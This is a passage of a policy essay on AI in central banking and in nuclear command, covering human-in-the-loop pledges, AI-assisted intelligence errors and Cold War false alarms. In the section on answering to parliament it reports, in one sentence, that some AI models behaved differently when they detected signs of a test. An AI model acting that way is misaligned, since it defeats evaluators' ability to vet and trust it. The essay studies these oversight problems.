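Danielsson thinks AI is well suited to routine supervision and may come to outperform economists at recommending interest rates with a Taylor-type rule. He thinks people do better only in rare emergencies, among which he counts rapidly rising inflation. But people get little practice with these emergencies too, since by his own account a typical central banker meets one in a career. He credits people with a broad knowledge of history, politics and ethics, but language models have since learned from a great deal of writing on all three. The point about goals holds up better, because knowing a lot of history does not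 entitle a person or a machine to decide whose savings to protect.

He also values committees, whose members see the world differently. Several differently built models might provide some of that variety. Rajan asked three chatbots to make "Mary had a little lamb" more elegant and got three quite different verses, though this is weak evidence that they would differ on interest rates. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, however, expects most institutions to end up running the same few models.

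One compromise is to follow a rule in ordinary times and let people take over in an emergency, but someone then has to declare the emergency. If officials can do so whenever they dislike the formula's answer, they are again setting rates at their own discretion. Requiring a legislature's approval would make the commitment firmer, but might take too long during a bank run. People may also be unprepared to take over. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, an earlier article by Danielsson and colleagues, warns that years of good results would weaken contingency planning until switching the machine off was itself dangerous.

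### Inflation, jobs and politics

Even outside a crisis, an interest rate helps some people and hurts others. Suppose an oil shock pushes inflation to 5 per cent and output to 3 per cent below its sustainable level. Taylor's formula gives a rate of 7 per cent. If the weight on the output gap were 1 instead of 0.5, the rate would be 5.5 per cent. The lower rate would save jobs but let inflation last longer, and data cannot show which weight is right.

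Supporters of rules can answer that weighing stable prices against employment is already a political choice. Congress told the Fed to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment without saying how to weigh them, so unelected officials decide, and the public has to guess the weighting from how those officials vote. Legislators could instead debate the weighting and write it into law. This answer works for a published formula, but in a learned model, training would determine the weighting, and the engineers who chose the training objective might make a political decision without noticing.

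However, some of these judgments cannot be written into law in advance. If AI causes a surge in unemployment, according to Axios, the Fed will have to decide whether workers are moving to new jobs, which rate cuts can speed up, or are permanently shut out of work, which rate cuts can do little about. In Taylor's formula, this judgment is part of estimating the output gap. Someone would still have to make that estimate, and would take over much of the committee's power by doing so.

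### Answering to parliament

The Fed's chair testifies before Congress, and the ECB has to explain its policies to the European Parliament. Danielsson argues that legislators can ask human candidates how they would act in a hypothetical crisis, make them justify their answers, and dismiss or punish them if they fail. Punishing a machine would achieve nothing, as in the nuclear case.

A machine might be easier to vet than a central bank nominee, because examiners could run it through thousands of hypothetical crises. A nominee can answer only a few questions and may act differently once in office. But Brunnermeier points out that some AI models have also behaved differently when they detected signs of a test.

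Critics of the Fed think the accountability of its human policymakers is already weak. Hetzel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, argues that the Fed's legitimacy depends on transparent and accountable policymaking. Salter (2025), in *Fed officials like the mystique of being seen as financial technocrats*, wants to demystify the institution. A published formula would improve accountability even if it weren't binding. If the formula gave 5.5 per cent and the committee chose 4, legislators could ask the chair to explain the difference. An opaque model would be a much poorer benchmark, because the chair could not say why its answer differed from the committee's.

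Mustacchi is more concerned with the AI that central banks already use for advice. She wants the banks to record what each system produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for relying on it. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that restricting AI to advice can last. As officials come to depend on it, they may have no other analysis to compare with its recommendation, and the AI becomes the decision-maker although no law has given it that role.

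## The case that promising a human in the loop is not enough

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons could come to depend on AI advice, just as a central bank might. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of these weapons. Most critics of these promises support human control, but they argue that a government could keep its promise and still start a nuclear war because its leader trusted mistaken AI advice.

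### What seven states have promised

The table compares the main statements, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, and matches each to the five steps of a decision. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that governments have not spelled out which actions must stay in human hands, so the last column involves some guesswork.

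| Who promised | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | All five |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Authorising |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing |
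| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Authorising |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| India, statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Authorising |
| Russia, report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
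| United States, report to the same review, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | All five |

A state could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made while letting software detect an attack, judge it to be real and offer the leader a single response, as long as the leader approved it. The American, British and French paper seems to rule this out, because it requires human "control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing" a decision, which include sensing, assessing and recommending. But the three governments can't have meant this literally, because satellites detect launches automatically, and little could be more critical to informing a president about an attack. "Control and involvement" must therefore mean something weaker, perhaps that a person checks the satellite's report. The paper doesn't define the phrase, and as Shanahan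 points out, it doesn't mention AI either.

The American wording has also changed. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report leaves out those four words. Without them, the policy might allow a single person somewhere in the process instead of requiring one at every critical point.

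Russia and India have both taken clear official positions since October 2025, when Su and colleagues wrote that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had none. Su and colleagues did quote Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Russia's 2026 report is firmer and adds that the country's highest leaders exercise strict oversight. Even so, a Russian leader who switched on Perimeter in a crisis and left the rest to its sensors could claim to have played the decisive role. So could an American president who had chosen the responses in advance under Lowther and McGiffin's plan.

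Israel and North Korea are the two states without a statement. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it will control them. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to software.

### A resolution, a bill and a directive

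On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demanded human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system, not only the launch decision. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record.

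Most nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution. When a committee of the Assembly voted on it in November, eight countries voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that all the nuclear weapons states either voted against the resolution or abstained.

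Four governments that had promised human control, or soon would, voted against a text that demanded it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said it rejected a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The nuclear powers may also have disliked the repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons in the text on human control. But that text would not have legally bound them, so the vote suggests that they prefer to define human control for themselves.

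In 2023, members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", but it did not become law. Section 1638, which did become law, states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action. A spending ban would have been stronger, because officials may not spend money for a purpose that Congress has ruled out.

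The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. Trump's instructions give little detail about the update's content beyond the aim of adopting AI systems that respect the chain of command.

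The memorandum may affect nuclear weapons even though its public part does not mention them. Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Unless a classified document has replaced that ban, the American promise to keep a human in the loop when *informing* the president now rests mainly on a sentence in a diplomatic report.

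### Mistakes that reach the leader through people

Critics focus on the word "informing" because software can influence a decision long before anyone makes it. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages, and the model wrongly describes a military exercise as preparation for an attack. A second analyst uses the summary in an estimate of the enemy's intentions. An ambiguous warning arrives a day later, and an officer who has read the estimate reports high confidence instead of medium. People handled the information at every stage, and the president may never learn that AI contributed to the report.

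Shanahan thinks this indirect influence is harder to control than automated launch, because so many systems feed into nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many more tools for intelligence and conventional war connect to them or could. He particularly worries about language models, which analysts can use far from any nuclear command post.

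A recent incident resembles this scenario. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because an analyst using AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought it had "almost started a war".

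No pledge about nuclear launch would have applied to the ship. But the report doesn't establish how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered, and people may have caught it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies war games at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

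Slovic, a psychologist, and Lin, who studies technology and security, make a broader version of the argument in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They argue that existing AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Slovic is best known for research on psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Software that presented nuclear strike options as a ranked list, with expected deaths beside each, could plausibly weaken the reluctance to kill that supporters of human control count on, though nobody has tested this on a president.

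### Too little time to disagree

A leader who doubts a machine's assessment needs time to check it. Governments discussing conventional autonomous weapons have worked out what an operator needs to be in control. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 UN report lists enough information about the system and the situation, the ability to exercise judgment, and the power to limit, change or stop what the system does. A president with seven minutes to decide can refuse to launch, but would have little chance to find out how a program arrived at its confidence score, or whether two apparently separate reports came from the same data.

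Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if AI speeds up a crisis so much that people need AI to keep up. A state could slow down, but that would put it at a disadvantage against an enemy that didn't.

Conventional wars offer some evidence of what happens when software produces recommendations faster than people can check them. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members for bombing and was wrong in up to 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army disputed this account and said that analysts examined each target independently.

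On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck 1,000 targets with the help of an AI-enabled command system called Maven. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, probably because of outdated data. To illustrate the workload, one officer checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each, though the military surely divided the work among many people and did some of it beforehand. A president would face only one decision, but might have no staff with time to check it.

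### Blame without control

A promise that a person will approve each decision can also change who takes the blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people usually cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Officials can then feel justified in using a faulty algorithm because someone is supposedly checking it, and they can blame that person if it fails.

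The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the company or the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

For example, in 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona failed to classify a woman crossing the road as a pedestrian and killed her. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on a backup driver, who was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the dull and difficult task of watching a machine that usually worked.

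In nuclear command, the person most likely to take the blame for a machine's error is an officer who has about three minutes to endorse a program's assessment. Russia's position would make it difficult to judge whether that officer had real control. In a December 2024 document, it told the UN that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force, but opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them.

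Green's evidence comes from civilian government, and nuclear crews train constantly and know the stakes, but his proposal applies to nuclear command too. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people can oversee algorithms.

### Nobody can inspect the code

Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. Arms control treaties usually limit things that outsiders can count. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and check how many warheads a missile carried.

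Software is harder to inspect than missiles. States would want to keep their code secret, as Schwartz and Horowitz pointed out. Even if a state showed its code, the inspector would have to confirm that it was the code in use, and an operator could replace it within minutes of the inspector leaving. With a learned model, even full access might not be enough, because the inspector could not tell from the billions of numbers inside it how it would respond to an unfamiliar warning. An inspector could confirm that an officer has to turn a key, but not that the officer would ever refuse.

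Each side therefore has to plan for the possibility that the other has broken its promise. A government that suspected its enemy of automating retaliation might be more cautious, as Perimeter's supporters would hope. But it might also look for ways to disable the system in the first minutes of a war, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

### Remedies

Ending launch on warning would do the most to give leaders more time to decide. A leader who intended to wait for proof of an attack would need fast software less and could question its output more. Su and colleagues suggest that the risks of launch on warning could give states a reason to negotiate over AI, but they also find that states seem to be holding on to the practice more firmly. American officials think China may be adopting it, and a retired Chinese missile officer claimed in 2020 that China could already retaliate before an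 enemy's weapons landed.

A bare promise to wait would be as hard to verify as a promise about software, although inspectors could check physical measures such as storing warheads away from missiles. Waiting also puts land-based missiles at risk and would not prevent a slower crisis like the one over the Chinese ship.

Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a declaration in which a group of Nobel laureates asked for more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and for at least two people to be involved in any decision to use them. A second person might stop a reckless leader but would help less against a false report, since both people would probably be reading the same briefing.

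*Independent warning channels* address false reports more directly, but they offer little protection if all their data passes through one unreliable program. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two sensors each have a one in a hundred chance of a false alarm, and the chance that both give one is one in ten thousand. If a single program combines their data and has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly reporting an attack by itself, the total risk rises to about eleven in ten thousand.

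To prevent this, a state could have one team read the radar without AI and without knowing the program's conclusion. This would take some extra time, and requiring the team and the program to agree would lead to more missed attacks. But a state could do this alone and benefit even if its enemies did nothing. Enemies have found it harder to share data. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging information on missile launches, but they never opened it.

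Williams recommends *fail-safe reviews*, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear systems for ways they could cause accidental or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out after 2022, and she wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she thinks neither assumption may hold for AI. A review needs no treaty and could uncover hidden connections between systems. But governments could ignore its findings, and because most of the findings would be secret, the review would do little to reassure other countries.

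*Limits upstream of the decision* would apply to the software that supplies the evidence. At a minimum, Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, and bans where the combined effects would be too dangerous. Disclosure is easy, but an "AI-assisted" label would not help a president who has only minutes to decide. It would be more useful to the officers who prepare the assessment, because they have time to check the original data.

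It is hard to decide where the limits should begin. Limits on nuclear systems alone would not cover cases like the Chinese ship, while limits on all military intelligence would conflict with Trump's order to make advanced AI models available across national security agencies "without delay". *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a middle position, which is to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons would then apply to that software as well as to drones and missiles.

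Su and colleagues also suggest agreements about behaviour, modelled on the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1989 that regulated dangerous encounters between their forces. Each navy could see whether the other's ships kept their distance without inspecting anything on board. States could similarly agree not to send autonomous aircraft or submarines near each other's nuclear forces. Such agreements can be checked without inspecting code, but only for actions the other side can observe, which excludes assessments made inside a command post.

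### A vague promise may still help

Defenders of the existing pledges don't claim the pledges are sufficient. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement with the United States "a valuable first step" and acknowledge that much work remains. The pledges at least rule out the simplest dangerous design, in which a machine launches without anyone's approval. Shanahan agrees that this risk is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. Vague wording also makes it possible for rivals to agree on a sentence when they can't agree on a definition of control. An official ordered to build an automatic launch system could cite that sentence in objecting, and legislators could ask whether the government still meant it.

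Another reply is that AI is the wrong thing to worry about. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the main danger is political leaders. It is true that a human in the loop may also be reckless, but this does not answer the critics, whose argument is about people acting on bad information.

Sceptics think vague promises of human control can do harm. Su and colleagues cite experts who consider such promises "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules back them up. Officials from non-nuclear states worry instead that praising human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their resistance led the United States to drop a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

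If Green's argument applies to nuclear weapons, the promise of a human in the loop could make governments more willing to adopt AI. In March 2025, Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. This is only weak evidence that the promise encouraged the use of AI, because he would probably have wanted the software even without it.

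The UN resolution is also worth less as a first step if nothing follows it. RSIS credits it with creating a place for further talks, but according to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, rivalry and uneven commitments are likely to limit what the resolution can achieve. The Arms Control Association reported that, as of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not holding any talks on how to put human control into practice. A government could start without such talks by publishing a list of the nuclear command tasks it will not give to software.

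## Did people stop the false alarms?

Supporters of human control often cite the Cold War's false alarms as proof that people are a good safeguard. American officials made the same argument at the time. In June 1980, after American computers had falsely reported Soviet missile attacks twice in four days, the Soviet ambassador asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about the alarms. Muskie answered that false signals created no danger of war because human judgment came in between, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

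Memos written within days, a Senate inquiry and a government audit provide good evidence about the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The evidence about two later alarms, in the Soviet Union in 1983 and in Russia in 1995, comes mostly from what participants told journalists.

### Thousands of lesser alerts

When American sensors detected something odd, officers at the main command posts compared their data in a telephone conference, which had three levels. A missile display conference involved only duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

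In their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held over 18 months.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

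Nearly all these conferences began because a sensor detected something real, such as a heat source that resembled a missile, or because crews had adjusted a sensor. Designers made the satellites sensitive so they would not miss a launch. Possible threats came up about twice a week. NORAD also estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of these errors before June 1980.

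In one of the four threat assessment conferences, an officer skipped a step that the procedure called for. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, the White House officer who opposed launch on warning. A radar on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It had in fact detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have brought in the defence secretary and the national security adviser. The officer considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. His judgement mattered, but it depended on the lack of a second radar report, and he skipped only a telephone call.

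Officers also used their knowledge of the order in which sensors should detect an attack. In June 1978, a computer error at a radar in North Dakota set off a seven-minute conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, explained to his superior that this radar was one of the last that would detect incoming missiles, so a report from it alone was unlikely to mean an attack. In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four real missiles in a training exercise, and the range of possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

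### 9 November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The computers automatically sent the same warning to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which at the time controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) includes a secret report to President Carter in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the next few minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Officers there and at Strategic Air Command also received some data directly from the sensors, and in less than a minute they noticed that this data did not match NORAD's. NORAD's own staff began to notice contradictions at about the same time. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should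 have been tracking them were working normally and detected nothing, and the warning satellites had detected no launches. Within six minutes of the first alarm, the conference had concluded that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off. So had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Sources disagree on whether nuclear forces also reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his account was secret and written soon after the event, so it is probably the better evidence.

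The most famous story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but by most accounts that alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time. The hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, and a faulty chip produced numbers similar to 2,200 that night.

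Accounts also differ about the cause. The usual one, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. UPI (2019) also describes a blunder at NORAD. Investigators found that a simulated attack had entered the live warning system, but they never found out how. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. In his letter to the head of the Air Force, he left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both" (Hartinger, 1980).

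NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials had refused for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, reports that the government built a separate test facility for $16 million after the alarm. Brown had told Carter that a new ban on connecting the test computer without warning everyone had made a repeat impossible.

Test data nevertheless appeared as real twice more in March 1980, before the separate facility opened. On 5 March, a radar's computer processed a simulated target as a real one. The next day, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite station in Australia let simulated data through. One memo in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes that mistake to the operator in Australia, while another attributes it to the American station that gave the instructions. Staff caught both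 errors immediately, and no forces reacted. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice.

### 3 and 6 June 1980: zeros that became twos

The next large false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. The table combines the senators' account with Brown's explanation to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first display | What the screens showed | What people did |
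|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch |
| Under 2 | | The duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| Soon afterwards | Strategic Air Command: nothing | Crews switched off their engines but stayed in the aircraft |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | Officers continued looking for the source of the error |
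| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed | The duty officer called a display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | The Pentagon ended the conference |
| 33 | | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and each command post had different numbers on its screen.

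The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under standing procedures, the conference also triggered preparations in case of an attack, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground.

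At first nobody knew what had gone wrong. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter that the unanswered questions had disturbed the Pentagon so much that it ordered a review going far beyond this case. Investigators eventually blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers couldn't see what they were sending.

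On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. A program that engineers had installed to catch the error failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Officers did not raise this alarm to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), although GAO lists it as one. In later tests, NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, a result that Carter marked with an exclamation mark in his copy of Brown's report.

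Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO's auditors thought that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and a GAO witness told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were probably right that a nuclear launch was not close, because no conference involving the president ever took place. But they also asked, and couldn't answer, whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown had a similar concern, and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

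### 26 September 1983: five missiles

In the autumn of 1983, Soviet leaders were more afraid of war than American leaders had been in 1979. The KGB's main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a top-secret American review later concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year.

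Stanislav Petrov was on a 12-hour night shift at a command centre near Moscow, where a computer analysed satellite images of American missile fields. The system was new, and Korducki (2025) explains in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that it was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to respond to an attack. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a screen showed a launch warning. The computer gave the report its highest reliability rating, then reported four more missiles.

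Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. About five minutes after the first siren, he reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he later explained that an American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not five, and that he didn't trust the new satellites. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Soviet investigators eventually concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

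Petrov told interviewers that he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. He also said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that a colleague trained mainly to follow orders might have reported an attack.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported the warning as real. He did not control any missiles. His report would have gone to the General Staff and then to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, who was seriously ill. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several sources. The radars would have provided evidence against the warning before any missiles could have landed. But frightened leaders might have started preparing to launch before then, and American intelligence might have noticed.

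Petrov may also have had less control over the warning than most retellings suggest. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the Washington Post in 1999, wrote that the computer was reporting several missiles so quickly that it had already alerted the General Staff automatically. If so, the alarm had already gone up the chain when Petrov called to tell the General Staff he thought it was wrong. He was the officer who knew the system best, so his advice was valuable, but it falls well short of showing that he alone prevented a war.

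### 25 January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets they normally used there and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

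A radar near Murmansk detected the rocket within minutes. Its speed and early path resembled those of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners had long feared that an enemy would begin an attack by exploding a single warhead high above Russia to blind its radars. The duty officers alerted their superiors, and for the first time in an emergency, the alarm reached the briefcase that a Russian president would use to authorise a nuclear launch. Boris Yeltsin consulted his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. By the usual account, radar tracking showed about eight minutes after the launch that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It landed in the sea near Spitsbergen after 24 minutes.

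Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Some American analysts have since called the incident the closest Russia ever came to launching by mistake. Others doubt that the danger was that great. An active briefcase lets the president see the warning and talk to the military, but does not mean that he is about to order a launch. Yeltsin was also losing support over his war in Chechnya and may have liked the chance to appear in charge. Relations with Washington were good, so there was no obvious reason for an attack. Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol, who studied Russia's warning system, pointed out in 2000 that its satellites could still watch the American missile fields and would have shown that no missiles were coming from there.

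Claims that Russia was minutes from launching go well beyond the published evidence. No public document shows what options the officers gave Yeltsin, or whether they recommended any.

### What an automatic system would have done

A fully automatic system with the same inputs might have launched in some of these cases, depending on the rule its programmers chose for combining those inputs. The rule could be to launch whenever the main warning computer reports an attack or, more cautiously, only when a different kind of sensor also detects one.

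| Alarm | Launch on the main computer's report | Launch only if another kind of sensor agrees | What did most to stop the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes | No | Direct data from satellites and radars |
| June 1980 | Yes | No | Direct data from satellites and radars |
| September 1983 | Yes, unless five missiles were too few | No | Petrov's judgement, then silence from the radars |
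| January 1995 | Only if a single missile was enough | Possibly, if a satellite had seen the rocket | The rocket's path |

The table is weaker evidence for human judgement than Muskie's answer suggested. In both American alarms, people were right mainly because they had a second source of data, and software could have compared the two sources. Strategic Air Command's duty controller used little judgement in sending crews to their bombers, because his orders required it after any indication of an attack. After the June alarms, the command changed his orders so that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's report with the sensors first.

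The 1995 alarm was different because the rocket was real. Another radar would have detected it too, and a satellite watching the Norwegian Sea would have picked up its exhaust. Even with both working properly, the rocket's purpose could have remained unclear. Software could have calculated where it would land, probably faster than the officers did, but the simplest way to avoid the alarm would have been to forward Norway's letter.

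Petrov's case is the best evidence for human judgement, because he had to report before the radars could confirm or refute the warning. He doubted it mainly because he expected a real attack to involve a great many missiles. That reasoning would not have exposed NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, which showed 1,400 missiles. It could also have been dangerous in 1983 if the United States had begun a real attack with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leaders.

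The officers relied on several clues, including the number of missiles, disagreement between screens, the order in which sensors reported, and a predicted impact that didn't happen. An engineer can now program a check for each of these, but only with hindsight. The engineers who built NORAD's system had not included a check on its outgoing messages, yet the officers needed no rule to notice that the numbers made no sense. This is the most persuasive argument for human control from these episodes.

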